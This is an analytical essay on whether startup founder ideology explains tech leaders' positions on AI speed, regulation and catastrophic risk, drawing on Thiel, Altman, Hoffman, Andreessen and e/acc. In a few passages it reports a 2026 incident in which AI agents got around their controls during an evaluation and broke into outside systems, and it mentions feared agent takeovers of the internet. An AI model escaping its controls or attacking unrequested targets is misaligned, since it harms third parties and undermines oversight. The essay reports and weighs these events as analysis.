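# Tech founders' beliefs and their positions on the speed, regulation and risk of AI development

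## The beliefs, the people and the choices at issue

Many of the people who build and fund artificial intelligence (AI) came up through technology startups, whose culture has its own doctrine about how great companies come about. Three beliefs from that doctrine make up founder ideology: founders should go after a huge market, back an optimistic conviction about the future even when most informed people reject it, and not let incremental feedback (the small, frequent signals from customers, tests and critics) set the company's direction. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, is the best-known teacher of this doctrine.

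These beliefs are about companies, but someone who holds them might also apply them to three choices about AI: how fast developers should raise the capabilities of their systems, what rules governments should impose, and how much risk of serious harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits. They might reason that every month of delay sacrifices a lot because the potential reward is enormous, that experts' warnings about AI deserve less weight because experts are usually wrong about bold plans, and that a minor AI accident means little because early bad news is mostly noise. A person could accept all of founder ideology when it comes to selling software and still reject each of these inferences.

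Tech founders disagree sharply about whether to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a coordinated slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed one, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). All five founded or co-founded companies, so beliefs that founders share cannot by themselves explain the split, though they might explain why all five want to keep building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities but also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Similarly, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable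 than people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Speed, rules and risk come apart

Several tech leaders hold positions that do not fit on a single scale from fast to cautious. Huang told a conference that AI companies should run as fast as they can and that market forces make new laws unnecessary. But he also said that a company should stop if its product seems out of control, as Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reported. Zuckerberg argued against an industry-wide slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation of AI systems but opposed limits that the leading AI companies would negotiate among themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*.

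The three choices therefore need separate evidence. Even if founders with strong faith in their own judgement oppose AI regulation more than other founders do, they may not accept more risk, because a person can distrust regulators and still be very careful with a product.

### Founders and hired executives

A tech leader is a founder, chief executive or major investor with influence over AI companies. Some are hard to classify because they founded one company and now work for another. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Demis Hassabis also co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google and is now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

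Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, is a clearer example of a hired executive, having joined the company long after its founding and risen through it. He has shareholders, competitors and a large financial stake in AI, as the founders do, but he did not get his position by starting a company that others thought foolish. If founder ideology matters, founders and hired executives at similarly placed companies should differ, on average, in what they want. If they don't, competition and money look like better explanations.

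Nadella's position in autumn 2026 was close to that of Amodei and Altman. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reported that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access to an AI company. A month later he called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI, according to *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But he also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and businesses not to depend on any single model provider. Such independence suits Microsoft, which sells access to many providers' models alongside its own.

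Other hired executives were less keen on slowing down. Asianet Newsable reported that Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom played down the debate's effect on demand, and that Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks called pacing a "ninja move". So the hired executives split much as the founders did. But eight or nine famous people are too few to estimate a difference between the two groups, and a proper comparison needs hundreds of companies.

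### Frontier companies and the dangers in dispute

A frontier company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A small firm that builds an app on someone else's model is not a frontier company. This distinction could become a legal one, because the law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would apply to frontier companies but not to smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

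Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values and its developers' intentions. In an example of failure from July 2026, OpenAI's models got around their controls during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei stressed that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, but conceded that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did very little economic damage. Responses to it may reflect founder ideology, since a leader who has learned to ignore small early signals would have every reason to dismiss it. Amodei treated it as one of his two main grounds for slowing down.

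Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but leaders often have different harms in mind. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those of July, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. TimesLIVE reported that Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, which doesn't rule out the kind of attack Amodei described.

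The dispute over speed largely concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. According to Diario TI, Amodei distinguishes the use of AI to help researchers from the full version, in which an AI system builds its successor without people. He believes that the process has started and has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, each gain speeds up the next, and a company that waits for clear proof of danger may have little time left to act on it. The same reasoning can also lead a company to move faster, since a rival a few months ahead might soon be impossible to catch.

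Venture capital is money that funds invest in young companies in return for shares. Most of these investments do badly, and one or two may earn more than all the others together, a pattern investors call power-law returns. A fund therefore has reason to prefer a founder with a small chance of building an enormous company over a founder with a good chance of building a modest one. It can survive many failures because it owns shares in many companies. People who would suffer from a catastrophic AI failure have no similar way to spread their risk, and it is an open question whether a fund's attitude to failure makes sense for them.

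### Four explanations of a leader's position

Suppose a tech leader opposes a new AI law. She may sincerely think the law is bad (conviction), or it might cost her company money (financial interest). Perhaps investors tend to fund people who dislike such laws, and would have passed her over if she had thought otherwise (selection). Or perhaps she would accept the law under less competitive pressure, but expects rivals to go ahead whatever she does (situation). More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

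A leader who holds a position out of conviction can be expected to keep it when it costs her money, and to apply the same principle where she has nothing to gain. Having held the view before it was profitable is also evidence of conviction. Altman gave his warning in 2015, years before OpenAI had a product to sell, although he went on to build the technology that worried him.

Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, describes how the political economists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra tested whether technology founders' support for free markets extends beyond self-interest. They asked one group whether Uber should raise its prices when demand is high, and another whether flower prices should rise on Valentine's Day or Mother's Day. Ordinary citizens split about evenly on both questions, while almost all the technology founders approved of the price rise in both cases. The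 founders do not make money from florists, so their answers suggest a real belief in free markets. Broockman was still sure that self-interest accounted for some of their political views.

A sincere person can also change her mind. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought they could learn a lot about those dangers from the models of the day. His position changed along with his view of the facts, so the change alone is not evidence of a hidden motive. Sincere convictions can also come from sources other than founder ideology, so proving that a leader is sincere would not prove that this ideology motivated him. Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and his views may owe more to that research than to anything he learned about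 startups.

If financial interest alone explains positions on AI development, they should change with a company's place in the market. A company should support limits that preserve the current ranking when it leads and oppose them when it trails. Several critics of pacing reason this way. Dorsey wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective", and Arora suggested that the campaign could be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy. Opponents of a slowdown also have financial interests. Broadcom's shares fell by 4.8% on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, Asianet Newsable reported.

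One can nearly always find a self-interested motive for a company's position after the fact. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later it announced a delay in training its next flagship model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). A cynic could call the delay an advertisement aimed at regulators and cautious customers. Had Anthropic sped up instead, the cynic could have said it was trying to please its new shareholders. An explanation that fits both outcomes gains no support from either. Self-interest is better supported as an explanation when someone uses it to predict which way a company's position will move, and the position then moves that way.

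If selection explains founders' views, future founders should hold those views before anyone funds them, founders who raised money should differ from equally able founders whom investors turned away, and years of running a company should change their opinions little. Gelfand reports that Broockman and Malhotra surveyed Stanford undergraduates and found that computer science students already differed from natural science students in the way founders differ from other people. This counts against the idea that owning a company creates the outlook, but it does not show that investors do the selecting, because these students had chosen their own subject and had no companies to fund.

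Selection can also favour caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice they knew it for. Leaders may sincerely believe a view even if selection explains why it is common among them. But selection would weaken the claim that startup culture taught them the view, since they would have arrived with it.

The explanation from situation rests on the prisoner's dilemma, which the analyst Gene Munster invoked when he predicted that no AI company would back off by much. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it takes the lead if the other slows down and avoids losing ground if the other races. So both race and end up with the outcome they liked less. If this explanation is right, we should expect leaders to support limits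 that bind everyone but hesitate to slow down alone. We should also expect founders and hired executives in the same race to behave alike, and a change of leader to make little difference. OpenAI's argument for common standards fits this explanation. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for rules that would let developers be careful without losing ground, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

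Zuckerberg denies that companies face this dilemma. He argues that an unsafe model exposes its maker to lawsuits and drives customers away, so each company has its own reason to take the time it needs. Whether he is right depends on how much of the harm from a bad model would fall on the company that made it, and in a catastrophe that share may be small. Anthropic put off its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for rivals to agree, which is some evidence against a strict reading of the dilemma, though six weeks is a modest test. Leaders who want to race for other reasons would also tell the public that "our rivals would do it anyway," so their conduct when a binding agreement is on offer would be more informative.

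No single kind of evidence can settle which explanation is right. Essays and speeches show the reasons that leaders are willing to give in public, often to people whose money or votes they want. A formal model can show what follows from its assumptions, such as how much risk a given gain in speed could justify, but not whether any leader accepts those assumptions. Surveys cover many more people, though respondents can slant their answers and those who reply may be unusual. Broockman and Malhotra wrote to more than 4,200 founders and chief executives, and about one in seven answered. Experiments can isolate a cause, as the question about flowers did, but usually with low stakes and with subjects who do not run frontier companies. Private emails and diaries show what people write when they are not addressing the public, but those that come out in court are from a few companies, and lawyers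 choose the passages. Conduct is the hardest to fake because it can cost real money, but the same act can have several motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

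## What founders' books and essays teach about building companies

Peter Thiel gives the fullest statement of founder ideology in *Zero to One* (2014), which he wrote with Blake Masters. The book grew out of a course Thiel taught at Stanford in 2012, and Masters (2012) published his write-up of the lectures as *Notes Essays*. Going from zero to one means making something new rather than copying what already works. Thiel thinks people have to start companies to do this, because large firms, governments and non-profits are bad at it.

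### Monopoly, secrets and definite optimism

Thiel thinks founders should aim for a monopoly, by which he means a company so good at what it does that no other firm can offer a close substitute, such as Google in search. Firms that sell much the same thing compete away their profits and can think about little except survival, whereas a monopolist can plan ahead. Sivers's reading notes, titled *Zero to One*, list the practical advice that a new technology should be at least ten times better than its closest substitute in some important respect, and that a startup should begin with a few thousand people who really need its product. Thiel distrusts founders who say they will take 1% of a $100 billion market. He wants them to build a huge company by dominating a small market first. *Book Summary*, an online digest of Thiel's book, gives two of his examples: PayPal started with high-volume sellers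 on eBay, and Facebook started with Harvard students.

Thiel looks for a market that nobody else has taken by asking, "What important truth do very few people agree with you on?" The business version of the question is which valuable company nobody is building. He calls a good answer a secret, meaning something important and unknown that a determined person could discover. "Our educational system is broken" may be true, but it isn't a good answer because many people already agree with it.

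In a review titled *'Zero to One' by Peter Thiel and Blake Masters*, Brikman (2014) thought Thiel enjoyed being a contrarian too much, and pointed out that contrarianism does not make an idea new or valuable. Thiel would accept the second point, since he told his students that when the herd isn't thinking, doing the opposite is just as random as following it.

Secrets are useful only to someone who believes that planning works. Thiel sorts attitudes to the future by whether people expect it to be better or worse than the present, and by whether they think anyone can know in advance what it will be like. A definite optimist picks a specific better future and builds it. An indefinite optimist expects things to improve but can't say how, so he keeps his options open. Thiel thinks the United States moved from definite to indefinite optimism in the late twentieth century. He illustrates the result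 with a founder who has just sold a company and, not knowing what to do with the money, gives it to a bank. The bank passes it to institutional investors, who spread it across many companies' stocks, and those companies try to generate cash to return to investors, all without anyone having an idea of what to build.

In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Thiel grants that heavy regulation holds biotechnology back but suggests that indefinite optimism may be the greater obstacle.

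Thiel blames much of this attitude, at least in Silicon Valley, on the dot-com crash. The NASDAQ index fell 78%, from 5,048 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002. In the book, he lists four lessons that surviving entrepreneurs drew from the crash and reverses each one.

| Lesson from the crash | Thiel's reversal |
|---|---|
| Advance in small steps, since grand visions inflated the bubble | Boldness is a better risk than triviality |
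| Stay lean and flexible, and experiment instead of planning | Even a bad plan beats having none |
| Improve on products that competitors already sell | Competition destroys profits |
| Concentrate on the product, since a good one needs no salespeople | Sales matter as much as the product |

Thiel calls the reversals "probably more correct" but warns that the opposite of a dogma isn't automatically true. Readers tend to remember the reversals better than the warning. Rekhi, for example, titled his commentary on the book *Peter Thiel's Anti-Lean Manifesto*.

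### Self-belief and speed

Altman published *How To Be Successful* in January 2019, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises very young startups. Thiel and others read drafts. The essay offers 13 pieces of advice, which Altman says he drew from watching thousands of founders. He recommends having almost too much self-belief and reports that the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion". He argues that people without self-belief find it hard to hold contrarian ideas about the future, which he thinks create most value. He also argues that a hard startup is easier to build than an easy one because talented people want to join something exciting.

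Altman qualifies this. He writes that he used to avoid criticism and now listens to it, assuming it is true, before deciding whether to act on it. He wants founders to find fast ways to test their ideas in the real world. In a Stanford talk included in STVP's *When to be contrarian* (2024), he told a student that the group is usually right and that a contrarian who is wrong is still wrong.

The evidence behind Altman's advice is weak. He says that people who vow to keep going until something works, and mean it, almost always succeed. But founders who meant it and failed are easy to forget, and an observer may decide afterwards that they didn't really mean it. He is probably right that most very successful people once held a correct view that others rejected, but we can't infer from this how many people held such views and were wrong. Thiel was aware of the problem and reminded his class that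 some 20,000 people move to Los Angeles every year believing they have the talent to become famous actors. PayPal closed a $100 million funding round on 31 March 2000, about two weeks after the market peaked, and the notes from his course call the timing fortunate.

In *Blitzscaling* (2018), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh advocate blitzscaling, which means putting speed ahead of efficiency under uncertainty. Hoffman told Fortune (2018) that a blitzscaling company grows its business and customer base fast, accepts that it will spend capital inefficiently, and commits to decisions with much less than full confidence. According to a passage copied into Njoo's notes on the book, Hoffman and Yeh justify this by claiming that being too slow carries a greater risk and cost than being wrong. They also tell founders to reduce the downside of the risks they take.

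Hoffman and Yeh (2019) write in *The Blitzscaling Basics* that a startup is ready to scale once it has a killer product, a large market and a strong distribution channel. A company that follows their advice gives up efficiency, meaning money and orderly management, but it need not give up any safety. Hoffman also said in Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* that being first to scale matters more than being first to move, which is true only in markets where the company that gets big first can keep its rivals out. In those markets, a hired executive who doesn't share founders' ideology would have the same reason to hurry. A leader's preference for speed is therefore weak evidence of ideology unless it persists where speed brings no such advantage.

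### What counts as feedback

Eric Ries, another Silicon Valley entrepreneur, took nearly the opposite view from Thiel in *The Lean Startup* (2011). Ries treats a business plan as a set of guesses. The founder builds the simplest version of the product that can test an important guess, called a minimum viable product, then offers it to customers and measures what they do. If the guess was wrong, the founder changes strategy, which Ries calls a pivot.

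Thiel objects that small improvements to an existing thing can lead only to a local maximum, according to Clark's notes on *Zero to One*. A walker in fog who always steps uphill will reach the top of whatever hill he started on, but he'll never cross a valley to reach a mountain. A founder with a definite plan may cross the valley, though for a long stretch things will seem to be getting worse by every measure.

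In his notes on *Zero to One*, Shen picked the demand for a grand plan upfront as Thiel's worst idea. PayPal's early history gives him some support. The company first planned to beam money between Palm Pilots, early handheld computers, and then switched to email payments. Advertising proved too expensive and deals with banks went nowhere, so it began paying people $10 to sign up and $10 for each referral, and growth took off. That looks a lot like Ries's method. Ries also expects founders to keep their overall vision through most pivots. He and Thiel disagree mainly about how much of the route a founder can plan in advance, and founders who admire both can reasonably claim to be consistent.

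Feedback can mean at least three things here: customer demand, expert criticism and evidence of harm. Customer demand shows whether people want the product and will pay for it, and Ries builds his method on it. Thiel discounts what customers say they want as a guide to what to build, but he cares a great deal about whether they buy. Hoffman's camp values customer demand too. The foreword to *Blitzscaling*, in the sample that Litres publishes, recommends speed especially to businesses that depend on having many members and getting their feedback.

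Thiel and Altman tell founders to withstand expert criticism more clearly than any other kind of feedback, since a plan that every expert liked would already have competitors. But they don't tell founders to ignore it. In *Notes for the new year*, Y Combinator similarly tells founders to respond to criticism by refining their approach rather than giving up.

Thiel, Altman and Hoffman say little in their advice on building companies about evidence that a product is hurting someone. The closest they come is a rule in *Blitzscaling* that founders should let some fires burn, meaning problems that don't immediately threaten a fast-growing company. A founder who applied that rule to injured customers or bystanders would be going beyond what the book says. A tech leader who used Thiel's argument for ignoring early signals to dismiss a small AI accident as noise would also be stretching it, because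 the argument is about whether a product will find its market.

### Why investors prefer the long shot

Thiel's taste for giant outcomes also has a mathematical basis in power-law returns. Take a fund of $100 million that puts $5 million into each of 20 startups. Suppose that 14 fail completely, three return the stake, two return three times the stake and one returns 50 times the stake. Ignoring fees, the fund gets back:

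3 × $5m + 2 × $15m + 1 × $250m = $295m

One company provides 85% of that. The other 19 together turned $95 million into $45 million.

Suppose the investor must choose between two founders. The first has an 80% chance of doubling the investment and will otherwise lose it all, so each dollar returns $1.60 on average. The second has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the investment and will otherwise lose it all, so each dollar returns $2.50 on average. The second founder is the better bet, even though she will fail 19 times out of 20. A fund that makes 20 independent bets like hers has a 64% chance of at least one giant success (1 − 0.95²⁰), while 20 bets on founders like the first can at most double the fund.

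The real figures that investors cite are at least as lopsided. Thiel told his class that the best investment in the 2005 fund of his firm, Founders Fund, ended up worth about as much as all the others combined. Fisher (2018), summarising the book's chapter on the subject, mentions that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz made 312 times its money on Instagram, but that this was still far less than the $1.5 billion in its fund. A speaker in STVP's *Dare to do legendary things* (2024) claimed that, of more than 10,000 new startups each year, ten create 97% of the value that investors and founders realise from startups.

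Thiel would object to a fund of 20 companies. He recommended seven or eight and said that investing in 100 starts to look like buying lottery tickets. But if each company has a 5% chance of giant success, a fund of seven has a 30% chance of at least one, compared with 64% for a fund of 20. To match the larger fund, each of the seven companies would need a chance of almost 14%. A concentrated fund therefore suits only an investor who believes he can pick companies much better than the base rate.

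These odds are harder on a founder than on a fund, because she has only one company and it will probably fail. Thiel told students that a failed founder may have learned nothing useful, or only how to fail again. Someone who believed she had a 5% chance might sensibly keep her job, so investors who want long shots need founders who think their own odds are much better than that. Altman's advice to have "almost too much self-belief" may be good for founders, but it also helps the investors who fund them.

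Investors can also turn away founders with modest goals. In a discussion during Thiel's course, Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, said there was nothing wrong with wanting a $50 million company, but that such a founder shouldn't take venture capital, or at least shouldn't tell the investors. Thiel added that a pitch promising a $20 million sale in 18 months would be a big red flag. Graham also doubted that investors have much effect on what companies do after funding them. These remarks suggest that investors select for ambition more than they teach it, though founders who have read the same books can learn to feign the ambition investors want.

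### Older roots and a critic

Some of this outlook is older than Thiel's course. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that West Coast technologists had combined hippie individualism with free-market economics, and expected computers to free people from the state. They objected that public money had paid for much of this technology. The description only partly fits Thiel, who admires the Apollo programme and complains that government now mostly moves money between people instead of choosing specific projects and carrying them out, as it once did.

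A more recent critic, Adrian Daub, who teaches literature at Stanford, argues in *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020) that the industry presents old ideas as discoveries and uses them to make its own choices look natural. He also distrusts its praise of failure, because a founder with money and connections can fail without losing much, while other people bear more of the harm.

A defender could reply that an old idea may still be correct, and that these authors are less naive about failure than the slogans suggest. Thiel said that nobody should take failure lightly. Altman wrote in a note added to his essay that he owed his position to being born incredibly lucky, and that he liked the idea of a basic income partly because it would let more people take risks. These remarks are a decent answer to the charge of naivety, but they leave open Daub's question about who bears the consequences of failure,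 which matters much more for AI than for most software.

### Carrying the doctrine over to AI

When an ordinary startup fails, its investors lose their money, its employees look for other jobs, and someone else can try the idea again. Altman advised people to look for bets that lose 1x if they are wrong and make 100x if they are right. That advice depends on the loss stopping at 1x. If one of the 20 companies in the example caused $10 billion of damage to outsiders, the fund might still record a loss of only $5 million. Spreading its bets also wouldn't protect the fund against the kind of internet hijacking Amodei fears, which would probably damage all 20 companies at once.

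The fund's accounts also leave out benefits to outsiders. Thiel told his students that the public is much better off because airlines exist, though the airlines themselves have never really made any money. He didn't consider them great companies for that reason, but their example also shows that a venture can disappoint its investors and still do everyone else a lot of good. If AI cured major diseases, patients would gain far more than shareholders. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people die while waiting for a cure. But a society that delays can still build the technology later, while one that suffers a large enough catastrophe may lose the chance. How much weight this difference deserves depends on the probability of such a catastrophe, which the startup books don't help to estimate.

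Founders of AI companies have a special reason to distrust experts. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had built something most experts thought impossible in the time it took, and that two of its researchers had scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) when conventional wisdom held that it didn't scale. In both of his examples, the experts underestimated AI. Many warnings of catastrophe are based on the expectation that AI will become very powerful, so these mistakes are no reason to dismiss the warnings. If anything, they make powerful AI, and the danger that comes with it, more plausible.

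Definite optimism can support either faster or slower AI development. Thiel contrasted a moon launch, for which engineers calculate the rocket's position in advance, with a startup that launches first and works out the route step by step. A leader who planned like the engineers might refuse to train a much stronger AI system until she had a detailed plan for controlling it. Ries's method fits better with releasing a system, watching what happens and correcting it, an approach that AI companies call iterative deployment.

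Altman has used Ries's method at OpenAI. Days after launching the video app Sora in 2025, he announced that the company would give rightsholders more control over how users could generate their characters, and promised to fix other missteps quickly. The method worked there to the extent that OpenAI could change the product before anyone suffered much. But in another essay that year, *The Gentle Singularity*, he warned that a small misalignment could do a great deal of damage when hundreds of millions of people use the system.

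Robert Moses, one of Thiel's own heroes of planning, shows how a definite optimist can overlook the people a plan harms. Moses rebuilt much of New York in the mid-twentieth century, at one point holding twelve government posts, and he bulldozed neighbourhoods to do it. Thiel recalled with some nostalgia that people of that era asked who would do such a project well, instead of whether anyone should do it. In 1965 protesters stopped a highway that Moses had planned through Greenwich Village. In his lecture, Thiel treats this as the end of an age of big projects, but the protest also let the people in Moses's path report harm to a planner who had little other reason to listen.

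Thiel's remarks about AI are mixed. In *Zero to One* (2014), he described computers as complements to people and argued that vague fears about the far future shouldn't stop anyone from making definite plans now. But in 2012 he had told his students that people probably underestimate the chance that some technological advance will destroy us. His argument in the book depended on the fears being vague and distant. Amodei's warning is specific and near-term, so a reader who believes him can accept Thiel's principle and still want to slow down.

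## Public arguments for building AI fast with few new rules

The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the greater danger is building AI too slowly. He set out much of the case for speed in two texts from 2023.

### Delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the development and spread of AI a moral obligation. He expects it to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a collaborator, and to make curing all diseases a realistic goal. Four months later, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he turned to the cost of going without. Any slowing of AI will cost lives, he wrote in a passage quoted by the news site 404 Media, and deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Laid out in full, the argument runs:

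- AI will prevent many deaths that would otherwise occur.
- Slowing AI development postpones this, and people die in the meantime.
- Slowing it would not prevent a comparable number of deaths.
- Therefore slowing AI development costs lives, and those who slow it are to blame.

Amodei also expects AI to help cure most major diseases, so he and Andreessen differ mainly over whether slowing down could save lives too. As a rough calculation, if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the approximately 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who treats the deaths from delay as decisive has to be very sure that the danger is tiny or that a delay would not reduce it.

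Andreessen wrote confidently that AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive, and that evolution never prepared it to fight for survival. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investor, objected that this short sentence makes a great many questionable assumptions. A chess program isn't alive either, but it still works towards a win. Safety depends on whether a system works towards results that people don't want, and it can do that without feeling anything.

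His argument was stronger when he asked people who fear catastrophe for a testable hypothesis and a way to know when danger is near. The incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, is a partial answer. It counts against his claim that people control AI as they control any other technology. It doesn't show that AI will set out to kill humanity, and someone defending his view could say that the agents merely took a hacking exercise too far. But the attack Amodei fears could happen without any hatred of people if more capable agents went wrong in the same way.

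Researchers could test the premise that faster AI means fewer deaths by tracking how soon better models lead to approved treatments. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI adviser, complained that some people assume smarter models lead directly to cures, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). A new drug still has to go through trials and manufacturing, which a better model may not speed up much. If trials are the bottleneck, pausing the training of new models for a few weeks would cause far fewer deaths than Andreessen's argument suggests, especially since researchers could keep using existing models.

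Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who has founded two AI companies, also calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he argues that getting to a good future requires working on the risks instead of treating the people who point them out as enemies. Andreessen could fairly answer that caution has victims too, and that cautious people seldom count them. For example, everyone can see when a bad drug harms a patient, but when a patient dies waiting for a good drug, there is no obvious person to blame. That is a reason to count both kinds of victim, not to assume that one kind is rare.

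Andreessen's argument draws on founders' belief in enormous goals. It also draws on their willingness to hold convictions that others reject, since he dismisses the widespread alarm about AI as a moral panic. But it has little of Thiel's definite optimism. Andreessen believes that a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation "spirals continuously upward" (Fortune, 2023). He trusts this process to produce good things without planning for a specific future, which is close to what Thiel calls indefinite optimism.

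Andreessen still held these views shortly before the summer incidents. In January 2026, his firm reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In May, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI is a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, nearly the same image he used in the manifesto. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of him in Spider's Web, says he gave no example of anything AI would make better for anyone.

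### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement which holds that speeding up technology, including AI, is the right moral choice. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who started the chip company Extropic. He wrote under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. Andreessen's manifesto lists the pseudonym among its "patron saints". *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) placed the manifesto in this movement.

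Verdon bases his argument on thermodynamics. He argues that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to form structures that capture and use more of that energy. He sees life, markets and AI as successive examples, and concludes that people should help intelligence grow and spread instead of restraining it.

Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A tumour is good at capturing energy, but that doesn't mean doctors should help it grow. The physics also doesn't imply that people will have a place in whatever comes next. According to its founding notes, the movement had no particular allegiance to biological life. Verdon can reply that societies that choose not to grow will lose out to those that do. That may be true, but someone can accept this prediction and still want people to agree on limits.

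Followers of e/acc generally put the existential risk from AI (the chance that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) close to zero. Some add that even if the risk were real, many competing AI systems in a free market would contain it better than a central authority could. The argument about deaths from delay would hold if the risk were that low, but such a low estimate is hard to justify. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 would require very strong evidence that developers can control systems more capable than any they have built.

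It is easier to test whether AI systems will keep each other in check. Evaluators can put many agents in a shared environment and see whether they report each other's attacks or join in. Amodei assumes they would cooperate in the attack he describes. E/acc draws more on the conviction that outsiders reject than on the other two beliefs in founder ideology, and its followers treat warnings as a lack of courage.

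### Stagnation and the danger of global control

Thiel doesn't put the risk of catastrophe near zero. He fears what people might accept in order to avoid it.

Peter Thiel's case for AI starts from his argument in "The End of the Future" (2011) that progress in energy, transport and medicine had slowed since about 1970, with computers a partial exception. He thinks politics turns nastier when the economy stops growing, because one group can then gain only at another's expense. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, a large change but not a total transformation. He still wanted to pursue it because he saw stagnation as the alternative.

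In autumn 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who takes power over the world in Christian prophecy. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he described a modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and named the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example. Without the theology, his argument is that fear of AI may be more dangerous than AI, because people who are frightened enough of technology will demand protection from it, only a world government could stop a technology everywhere, and nobody could escape or remove such a government if it became a tyranny.

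The weakest step in Thiel's argument is the claim that protection requires a world government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to phase out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and each country enforced the limits itself. Amodei's proposals for evaluators inside companies and a law for frontier companies also fall far short of a world government. Thiel could reply that AI is harder to limit by treaty because a country that cheats might gain a decisive advantage, so the controls would keep expanding.

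American controls on chip exports offer a real test of this reply. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a worldwide licence requirement. These steps look like the expansion that Thiel predicts. But Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the Trump administration refused to enforce the worldwide rule and rescinded it in November 2026, while requiring licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to stop smuggling. The change of government had a lot to do with these shifts. A world government would face elections only if its founders provided for them, so Thiel's worry about permanence would still apply to that extreme case.

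The stagnation thesis can also be partly tested. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found much slower productivity growth in the United States after 1970 than in the previous half-century, apart from a spurt around the turn of the century. But his main explanation was that inventions such as electricity and indoor plumbing can happen only once. If he is right, fear of technology isn't the main cause of stagnation, and overcoming that fear wouldn't end it.

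Thiel's argument depends heavily on definite optimism, since he wants people to choose ambitious projects and build them. It also fits awkwardly with his role as co-founder of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments. Douthat suggested that a global tyrant would find tools like Palantir's useful, and Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was helping to bring one about.

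### Markets, liability and new laws

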